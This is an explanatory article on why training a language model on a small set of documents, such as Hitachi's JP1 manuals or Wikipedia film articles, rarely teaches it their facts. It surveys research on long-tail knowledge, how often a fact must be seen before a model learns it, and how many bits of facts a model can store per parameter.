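# Why training a language model on a few documents often fails to teach it their facts

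## How facts enter a language model, and what counts as failure

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on trillions of words from the web and books, and it learns many facts as well as grammar. For example, it can name the capital of France without being given a document to consult. Researchers call what a model can state from its internal numbers alone parametric knowledge. The training text contains little from organisations' internal files, so companies, hospitals and law firms often train the model further on their own documents. They hope it will then answer questions about those documents, but it often does so badly.

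*Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Hitachi tried to teach a language model about JP1, the company's software for managing IT systems. They took Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, and trained it on 193 manuals, release notes and other references, which came to 18.3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They mixed in a larger amount of general Japanese text, then trained the model on 12,305 questions and answers that another model had written from the manuals. The model got better at predicting the relevant passages with each pass through the documents. But only 39% of its answers were correct when the team gave it ten real customer questions that the service desk had found too hard and passed on to specialists. JP1 experts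 also reviewed its answers to a set of twenty such questions, and judged ten not useful and none fit to send unchanged. The original model did a little worse, with thirteen answers judged not useful.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Meta's Llama-2 on 256 Wikipedia articles about 2023 films until it predicted nearly every word. The 7-billion-parameter version then answered 27.6% of short questions about the films, up from 9.5% before training. The original model answered 72.2% when given the right article in its prompt.

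### Predicting the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The sentence "Pietro Mennea ran for Italy" then has seven, if each remaining word counts as one. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. The training loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually came:

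$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here T is the number of tokens and w_t is the token at position t. If the model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.01, that token contributes about 4.6 to the sum; at 0.5 it contributes about 0.7. Training then adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters) by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights are the billions of numbers the network uses to transform its input. Papers often report perplexity instead of the loss, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 1, which Jiang and colleagues reached, means the model gives every token a probability of 1.

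Only the last of the seven terms measures how well the model predicts the country Mennea ran for. The other six measure how well it predicts an Italian name, a verb and a preposition, so the average can fall a long way before the model has learned the fact. The formula also rewards predicting "Italy" after "Pietro Mennea ran for", but not predicting the name when the question starts from Italy. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail on "B is A", a weakness called the "reversal curse". In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) suspect that this is one reason why training on a small set of documents teaches so little.

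### Adding to a finished model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of this process, and for strong open models it runs to about 15 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining applies the same loss to new plain text, usually from a single domain. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and desired answers, and counts the loss only on the answer:

$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

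where q is the question and a the answer, |a| tokens long. For the pair "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" and "Jennifer Lame", the model gets no credit for predicting the question. The usual recipe is continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning, as at Hitachi.

Either step can change all the weights, which takes a lot of computation. Training the best Hitachi model took 80 hours on 24 Nvidia H100 processors. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) require less. They freeze each large weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA and training adjusts only B and A. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and adapters of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), this cuts the number of trainable weights from about 16.8 million to about 131,000. Practitioners mostly use adapters for fine-tuning, but *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) also describes using them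 for continued pretraining on 100 million tokens each of medical and legal text.

New training can also damage what the model could do before. In the survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat this "catastrophic forgetting" as the main risk of continued pretraining. The most direct defence is replay, which mixes general pretraining text into the new material. When Hitachi's team left out the general Japanese text, the model memorised the JP1 passages slightly better, but it wrote worse answers even when the prompt already contained the conclusions it needed. With large corpora and careful training, the damage is moderate. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) checked which questions specialised coding and mathematics models got wrong that their general-purpose parents had got right. They found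 low to moderate losses, which were heavier in the mathematics models and lighter in larger models. Some of the loss was in the form of the answers. For example, a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then append some code.

For each question, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a search system to find passages in a document store and add them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Answering from passages in the prompt is called "open-book", as opposed to "closed-book" answering, in which the model relies on its weights.

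### How a model looks up a fact

The models in question are transformers, networks of a few dozen layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds two updates to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The vector x represents the token at position i after layer ℓ. The update a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The update m comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, which works on each position separately.

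Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and seem to store much of its factual knowledge. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the layers' formula, FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, has the form of a lookup table. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key, uses the function f to turn the match scores into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave human annotators the 25 training snippets that activated each one most strongly. The annotators found a recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text that ended in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". In the upper layers, the paired values tended to favour tokens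 likely to come next.

The later experiments of 2023 traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall whole facts, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", to which the answer is "Apple". First, attention gathers information from the name's tokens at its last token, where the early feed-forward layers add many associations. At the last token of "Iron Man", GPT-2's internal vector pointed to Marvel, Ultron and Stark, among others. Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then extracts from the name's vector the attribute that matches the relation. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the final position to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt,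 at somewhat earlier layers, lowered it by 35 to 45%.

More recent work complicates this outline without overturning it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that still yields the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one backup route. The parts of the model responsible for recall also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that models built on the Qwen design rely mainly on early attention layers for recall.

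In this picture, the model looks up a fact by the name of its subject, but ordinary prose often leaves that name out. The Wikipedia article on *Oppenheimer*, for example, has a sentence in the middle that reads "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", with no mention of the film. Training can lower the loss on "Jennifer Lame" by tying those words to the phrase just before them and to the rest of that particular article. The model may then be unable to answer a question that starts from the film's title, because it has stored nothing under that title. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that, to store the fact usefully, the model has to infer during training that "editing" means the editing of *Oppenheimer*.

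### Four things "learning a document" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model has learned a text if its loss on that text falls. In the second sense, the model can recite the text, continuing "Editing was handled by" with "Jennifer Lame" when the phrase appears in its original context. A fact that a model can reproduce from wording close to the training text is a stored fact. In the third sense, the model can give the same information closed-book when asked in other words, as in "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" A stored fact that the model can still give after the rewording is a recalled fact. In the fourth sense, the model can draw conclusions that the documents don't state. For example, Hitachi's manuals define a "job" in one place and a "waiting condition" in another, and a support engineer has to combine the two definitions to see that a waiting condition can control the order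 in which jobs run.

Papers do not always make clear which of these they test. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the last sense from the others, using 6,435 "factual" statements and 430 "inference" statements, each with its final word or words missing. The factual statements stay close to the source's wording, so a good score on them is closer to storage than to recall. Multiple-choice tests are also lenient, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Hitachi's team gave this as its reason for testing with real support questions, after an earlier study of JP1 used only multiple choice.

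Llama-2 reached the lowest possible loss on the film articles and still failed the third test on most questions. Fine-tuning it afterwards on questions about other film articles raised its score only from 27.6% to 30.3%. Hitachi's model failed at a later step. Its accuracy on 42 closed-book questions reworded from the relevant manual passages rose with training. To find which step was weak, Tsunokake and colleagues pasted ideal intermediate results into the prompt. On the ten support questions, the trained model with no passages in its prompt did about as well as the original model with the relevant passages, so the training had supplied the facts. But the trained model lacked the ability to reason from those facts to a solution. Its score rose significantly when the prompt contained the finished conclusions, though it still fell short of 100%. GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, scored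 above 90% with the same help.

Ten questions about a single product are weak evidence. The two experiments also used different kinds of training data, which probably matters. Hitachi fine-tuned on questions written from the JP1 manuals, so its training data included some of the facts in question form, while Llama-2's training data included no questions about its test articles.

### How small is small

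Continued pretraining has worked well in broad fields such as medicine, law and programming, which is partly why organisations expect it to work on their own files, but the amounts of text are very different. Yang and colleagues, who work with 265 articles and books, collected the corpus sizes of earlier projects, and Hitachi's corpus is a useful addition to their list.

| Model or study | Domain | Parameters | Domain text, in tokens |
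|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Programming | 7 to 34 billion | 520 to 620 billion |
| SaulLM-54B and 141B | Law | 54 and 141 billion | 520 billion |
| DeepSeekMath | Mathematics | 7 billion | 500 billion |
| Llemma | Mathematics | 7 and 34 billion | 50 to 55 billion |
| MediTron | Medicine | 7 and 70 billion | 46.7 billion |
| SaulLM-7B | Law | 7 billion | 30 billion |
| Minerva | Science and mathematics | 8 to 540 billion | 26 to 38.5 billion |
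| HEAL | Medicine | 13 billion | 14.9 billion |
| Tsunokake and colleagues | JP1 software | 72 billion | 18.3 million |
| Yang and colleagues | Articles and books | 8 billion | 1.3 million |

The smallest successful project used more than 10,000 times as much text as the 265 articles and books contain, and about 800 times as much as Hitachi had.

Recent models vary widely in how much continued pretraining they receive. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that the Intern-S1 Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory continued pretraining its scientific model on 5 trillion tokens, over half of them from the sciences. For the model's successor, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports 6 trillion tokens of text and of images with text. Google skipped continued pretraining for the text-only version of MedGemma, its medical model, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). It instead trained this version on a larger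 model's answers to medical questions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

Google could leave out the extra text because a good part of the public web is about medicine, and the model's original pretraining had covered it. A firm's private manuals were not in that pretraining. They also lack the repetition found in billions of tokens of medical text, where guidelines, abstracts and textbooks state the same fact many times in different words. Yang and colleagues estimate that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, and a manual may contain only one.

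## Facts that appear in few documents: counting the sources behind each answer

Most of the evidence on how often a fact must appear before a model learns it comes from ordinary pretraining on web text. The web repeats some facts millions of times, but far more facts, known as the long tail, appear in only a handful of documents each. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much worse models do on these facts. For each question in two standard test sets, they counted the pretraining documents relevant to the answer and compared the counts with how often models answered correctly without access to reference documents.

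### Counting documents about Dante and Florence

The test sets were TriviaQA, made up of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, made up of questions people had typed into Google. The 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text included the Pile, an 825-gigabyte mixture of 22 sources, and C4, 305 gigabytes of filtered web pages. The team ran an entity linker over all the pretraining text. This program finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. The run took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

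The team ran the linker on the questions too. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it picked out Dante Alighieri from the question and Florence from the accepted answers. The team then counted the documents that mention both. They dropped any question with a count of zero, because that probably meant the linker had made a mistake.

A document that mentions Dante and Florence may contain nothing about his birth. To see how often this happens, the team took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant but not enough. A count of ten therefore means about three documents that give the answer. Counting the documents that mentioned only one of the two entities predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose entities appeared together in fewer than five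 documents, that count had no correlation with accuracy.

The team tested two families of open models: BLOOM, which is multilingual, and GPT-Neo, which was trained on the Pile. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, and the model had to produce the exact answer to a fifth. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 25% on TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents and above 55% on those with about 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM was more than four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

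Later work with better counts found the same pattern. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus of 97 million web documents is public. For each question, they searched the corpus for documents containing the answer, then had another language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 confirmed documents as on questions with one to five. When there was no confirmed document, a 1.9-billion-parameter model got only 0.8% of the Natural Questions right. Versions with 561 million parameters got less than 1% right even when the corpus contained the answer, so below some size the number of documents makes no difference. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that fact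 frequency also predicts recall in OLMo, another model with public training data, and that the link appears early in pretraining.

Whether a model answers correctly also depends on the name the question uses for its subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about the same facts under different names. For example, Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Accuracy rose with the number of times the name in the question appeared in the pretraining text, and it often rose further with the total for all of the subject's names. Models did well with changes in spelling or punctuation but badly with initialisms such as NYT for The New York Times. This suggests they may struggle with company documents, which tend to be full of abbreviations.

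### Are rare questions just harder?

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered them. Five people had answered some questions in the Natural Questions dataset with the background text in front of them, so the team could score each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and the Wikipedia pages short.

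As a stronger check, the team first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. Both models made a single pass through their data. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full C4. On questions with few, the two models scored about the same, because the first model could hardly answer them either.

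So models learn common facts from the documents that the team counted. The experiment could not show much about rare facts, since the original model knew few of them to begin with. It also can't show how many documents the model needed to learn a fact, because the team removed every document in the corpus that mentioned Dante and Florence together.

In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain why a few documents teach a model so little. A fact's total influence on the weights is proportional to how often it appears in training. A fact on a single web page changes the weights in one training step, and the many later steps on other text partly overwrite that change. The model can also lower its loss on a rare name by making a generic guess. In their example, a model predicts that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

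Most of this difficulty disappears when the model has the right text in its prompt. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words around the answer from the right Wikipedia page, and accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts. Like the people, the models now did worse as the number of relevant documents rose. In practice, a search system has to find the passage first. To test this, they used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rarer words more weight. They put the top three Wikipedia paragraphs in the prompt. The models beat their closed-book scores at every document count, again especially on questions about rare facts, although BM25 was slightly worse at finding passages for those questions.

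Gu and colleagues found that exposure in pretraining still helps a little when the right passage is in the prompt. Adding the passage roughly doubled the accuracy of nanochat models with about 2 billion parameters on Natural Questions, from 20–25% to 47–52%, but the models still did better on answers that were common in pretraining. This is the opposite of the GPT-Neo result, possibly because the GPT-Neo passages came from Wikipedia, while the nanochat passages were excerpts from ordinary web pages.

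### How large a model would need to be

Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether a larger model could make up for scarce documents. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on the Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). They then extended the line and estimated that matching the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task, would take more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example of the size required, a thousand times smaller. Kandpal and colleagues do not explain the difference, though they note in an appendix that the required size varies between models and test sets. Even the lower figure is about 600 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model from 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters.

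They did not expect more data to help much either. When they counted relevant documents for the same questions in five corpora, the rank correlations between the corpora were 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one web corpus is usually rare in the others.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how recall varies with size in much newer models, using about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a given size became much better at reasoning in those years, but they recalled about as many facts as before. This fits the theory that a model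 can store only a few bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

The logarithmic relation has therefore held up, but the forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters now looks far too high. Li's results for the separate levels suggest why. A tenfold increase in size adds 30 points of accuracy at level 4, 8 points at level 6 and only 2 at level 7. Li describes each level with an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy stays low until models reach a certain size, then climbs steeply, then levels off. Extending the flat early part of such a curve as a straight line greatly overestimates the size needed for high accuracy. At level 7, where the best models score 22 to 28%, a line rising 2 points per tenfold increase would reach 90% only after about 30 more tenfold increases. BLOOM's scores on rare questions were low, so the 2023 forecast probably extended the early part of a curve too.

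Some of this shape comes from how Li chose the questions. Li assigned each question a level based on which of six reference models could answer it, so smaller models were bound to do badly on the upper levels. Still, GPT-5.5 answers 67% of the level 6 questions. OpenAI does not publish the model's size, but Li estimates from its overall score that it has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

### Size and frequency in one formula

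Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured rarity without using any model's answers. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. For each topic they looked up the number of works in OpenAlex, a public index of research. It ranged from about 1.2 million works on climate change to 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Software checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier, and the team combined the result with a rating of relevance into a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

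$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, P is 1,600. The formula predicts a score of 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on rural school dropout, and the model's actual scores were 0.90 and 0.43. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, and probably more in practice. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.) The coefficients also imply that having ten times as many works on a topic improves the score about as much as doubling the size of the model.

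Fifty trillion is a twentieth of the lower 2023 figure, but the task is also easier, because a model that lists ten references can give the ones it learned best, while a quiz question is about one particular fact. Small models still often failed. The software could verify 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 produced with 1 billion parameters. Eight of that model's nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models also gave correct references to less famous papers. The median citation count of Llama 3.1's correct references was 2,419 at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion.

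The number of works in OpenAlex only approximates the number of training documents, which most developers do not publish. A topic with more papers has more facts to learn and more repetition of each, so the count does not separate the two. The study only observed finished models, so it cannot prove that frequency causes recall.

### Facts on which sources disagree

A model can also know only part of what its training documents contain about a fact. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts on which sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's birth date, which some web pages give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The team built 1,094 questions about such facts from documents that a standard quality filter would remove from pretraining data. They counted an answer as complete if it gave both accounts without errors, partial if it gave only one,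 and a failure if it gave neither or contained an error. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5.48% of the time on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best of the models with over a trillion parameters, reached 52.38%.

Kimi K3 failed outright on only 2.4% of the questions, while the small models failed on about 62% on average. When Kimi K3 did not answer completely, it usually gave one account and left out the other. Similarly, as Qwen3.5 grew from 2 to 397 billion parameters, its failures fell from 81% to 8.5%, but its partial answers rose from 17% to 59%. The benchmark is also a lenient test of rare facts. Its questions come from obscure pages, but Mother Teresa's birth date, for example, surely appears on many others.

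Pan and colleagues then counted the documents in their own corpus that supported each account. Failures were fewer when more documents supported the common account, and answers were more complete when more documents supported the less common one. An organisation's files contain similar disagreements, for instance when a release note changes a limit that a dozen older manuals still give. A model trained on those files may well learn only the old limit.

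### From documents to exposures

These studies count documents, but an organisation with a single manual can train on it as many times as it likes. Each time training shows the model a text stating a given fact counts as one exposure. In a single pass through web text, a fact gets roughly as many exposures as there are documents stating it. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) controlled the number of exposures directly by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, in which each person's facts came up between 1 and 256 times. In runs that mixed the biographies into web text, the models rarely learned facts with eight or fewer exposures, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

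The experiment tested whether lower-precision arithmetic slows this learning. Developers commonly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia now offers a 4-bit format called NVFP4. Models trained in NVFP4 needed 1.32 times as many exposures as those trained in 16-bit to reach the same recall when they trained on biographies alone, and 1.52 times as many with the web text mixed in. The loss on held-out text differed by only 0.5% and 2%, respectively. In the runs on biographies alone, half of the tokens that stated a fact were about people the model saw 256 times, so slower learning of the rare facts barely changed the average loss.

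The 4-bit rounding adds noise to the gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight. The noise makes the training algorithm's steps smaller and less accurate. Raising the learning rate did not remove the harm. Switching to 16-bit numbers for the last fifth of training did not repair the model's knowledge of rare facts it had seen before the switch. These models had only tens of millions of parameters, so the exact ratios may not hold for large ones. But an organisation that trains in 4-bit and watches only the loss could miss the problem.

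### One document, many passes

Repeated training on a small corpus removes one cause of the long-tail problem. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on 265 articles and books, it saw each fact again on every pass, without trillions of tokens of other text in between. Kandpal and colleagues suggested that more passes over less data might help models memorise facts. If only the number of exposures mattered, a hundred passes over one manual would teach its facts as well as one pass over a hundred documents that state them.

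But a hundred documents usually state a fact in different words and alongside different facts, and the web counts cannot separate the effects of this variety from the effect of the number of exposures. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) come closer in *LMEnt*, where they trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone, for one, two, four or six passes. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, the models got 7.4% right overall, but 66% right when the subject and the answer often appeared in the same passage. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on facts that appeared in fewer.

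The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 13.9% on the same questions, and most of its lead came from rare facts. Its developers pretrained it on about a thousand times as much text as Wikipedia contains. A fact that is rare on Wikipedia may appear elsewhere on the web, so other documents probably helped where extra passes over the same ones had not. The comparison is rough, since six passes are not many and the two models differ in other ways. Jiang and colleagues tested repetition more stringently. Llama-2 learned the film articles they used almost word for word but still answered most of the questions incorrectly.

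Lu and Zhang's experiment looks more hopeful for private documents. Its invented people appear nowhere else, yet the models learned facts about them from a few dozen exposures. Those exposures varied somewhat, because each biography stated its facts in random order, using sentences drawn from five templates. The test reused one of those templates, cut off just before the answer, so it measured whether the models had stored the facts. TriviaQA's questions were written without copying the wording of the pretraining documents, so they measure whether a model can recall facts. For a model of that size, a few dozen exposures is therefore probably the minimum for answering a question in new words.

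## How many facts a model can hold

Repeating a manual during training helps only if the model has room for its contents. Researchers call this the model's capacity and usually state it in bits per parameter. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Researchers measure capacity by training models on increasing amounts of data, whose information content they can calculate, until the models stop storing more.

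### Two bits per parameter, or 3.6

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birth dates and employers. They defined the capacity ratio as:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

N is the number of people and P the number of parameters. There are 160 million possible names (N₀) and about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of details (S₀). The model's losses on the names and the details are p₁ and p₂, summed over the tokens instead of averaged, and dividing them by ln 2 converts them into bits. These losses exclude the words around the details, such as "was born on". If the model has learned nothing about the details, p₂ equals ln S₀ and cancels the log₂ S₀ term. If it knows them all, p₂ is zero and each person's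 details add 47.6 bits. With the names included, ten million people come to about 516 million bits.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the ratio peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1. The models could also recall the facts they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, and only models right at their limit lost some accuracy.

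The model's design made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Even models without feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits, so attention layers can store facts too. Rounding the finished weights to 8-bit numbers did not lower the ratio, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

Other text in the training mix can reduce capacity much more. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the tokens described 100 million other invented people, too many for the model to learn. At 100 exposures, this cut the capacity for the useful facts 20-fold. Even at 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without the extra text. Filling the same seven-eighths with repeated text about only 1,000 people did not reduce capacity. Putting a marker at the start of each useful biography shrank the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the model learned which text was worth storing. An organisation that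 mixes general text into its training could easily try this on its own documents.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens instead. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so carried 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. They measured what a trained model θ had memorised about a dataset x as:

$$\text{mem} = H(x) - H(x \mid \theta)$$

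H(x) is the information in the dataset, and H(x | θ) is the number of bits still needed to write it down with the model's help, which is calculated from the model's loss. Capacity is the highest value of mem across datasets of different sizes. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences, which is 3.65 bits per parameter. Across all the models, average capacity was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little.

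The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model trained on biographies also has to store grammar and sentence patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li's formula leaves out. Random data has no such patterns to learn, so every stored bit counts. The training also differed in length. Morris and colleagues ran a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, enough to show a model each of 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times. They describe their figure as a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible weights. For facts in ordinary prose, 2 bits is the more relevant and more cautious figure.

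### Counting facts instead of bits

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted whole facts. They took them from a table of 10 million companies and trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters to fill in a value, such as a founding date, after a sentence that named the company and the attribute. The memorisation rate, MR, is the share of training facts for which the model gives exactly the right value after the same sentence. Capacity is then the size of the largest set of facts D that the model can memorise almost completely:

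$$C = \max |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{MR}(D) > 95\%$$

For a fixed number of passes through the data, the number of facts a model could hold rose linearly with its number of parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity increased with more passes, then levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models could hardly memorise facts accurately.

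The team then repeated the experiment with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model trained for 100 passes would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all of it. That is 67 parameters per fact, or 133 bits at 2 bits per parameter. Choosing one answer from 100 million equally likely candidates takes only 27 bits, so the estimate is probably high more because training was short than because the facts need that much room. DeepSeek V4 Pro already has more than 1,000 billion parameters, but ordinary pretraining does not show a model every Wikidata fact 100 times.

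The models also used more room than the facts logically required. Memorising both who legally represents a company and which company that person represents took as much room as memorising two unrelated facts. The difference between two companies' longitudes also took as much room as an unrelated fact, although the model could in principle have calculated it from the longitudes. The models saved room only when two attributes of the same company were closely linked, such as its type and the code for that type.

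### The smallest model that holds N facts

In October 2026, a new study appeared to show that transformers store facts far more efficiently than this. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise N random facts without a single error. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, and every subject, relation and object had its own token. The models trained for up to 40,000 exposures per fact, with carefully tuned settings. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest sufficient width d (the length of the model's internal vectors) grew only with the logarithm of N:

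$$d = 2.756 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

In this experiment, the model that held 49,920 facts had about 321,000 parameters. The token table, which held one vector for each of 16,643 tokens, made up 99% of the model, and the attention and feed-forward layers needed only 4,617 parameters. Each fact carries about 14 bits, so the dataset holds about 700,000 bits, or 2.2 bits per parameter of the whole model. For all the datasets with at least 1,560 facts, the figure was between 2.04 and 2.19.

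The logarithmic rule probably does not carry over to large language models, because their vocabulary does not grow as they learn more facts. Basareh and colleagues did not test the rule with a token table of fixed size, but they showed how much the training method matters. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the parameters outside the table had to grow roughly as N^1.5. Part of the gap between published capacity estimates may therefore come from differences in how well each team trained its models.

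Theory also supports a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that one transformer block can store F facts with a number of feed-forward parameters proportional to F log F. Picking one answer out of F takes log₂ F bits, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the information stored.

### Can the long tail be compressed?

If every parameter holds only a few bits, an outsider can estimate a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. Li designed the test of about 1,300 questions for this purpose. Among the 93 open models, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li then estimated each model's size from its score, using a fit to the other models. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models, but the 90% prediction range extends roughly a factor of three in each direction.

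Some of the models were mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. For these, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than the number used per token (R² = 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same in their small models. One with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

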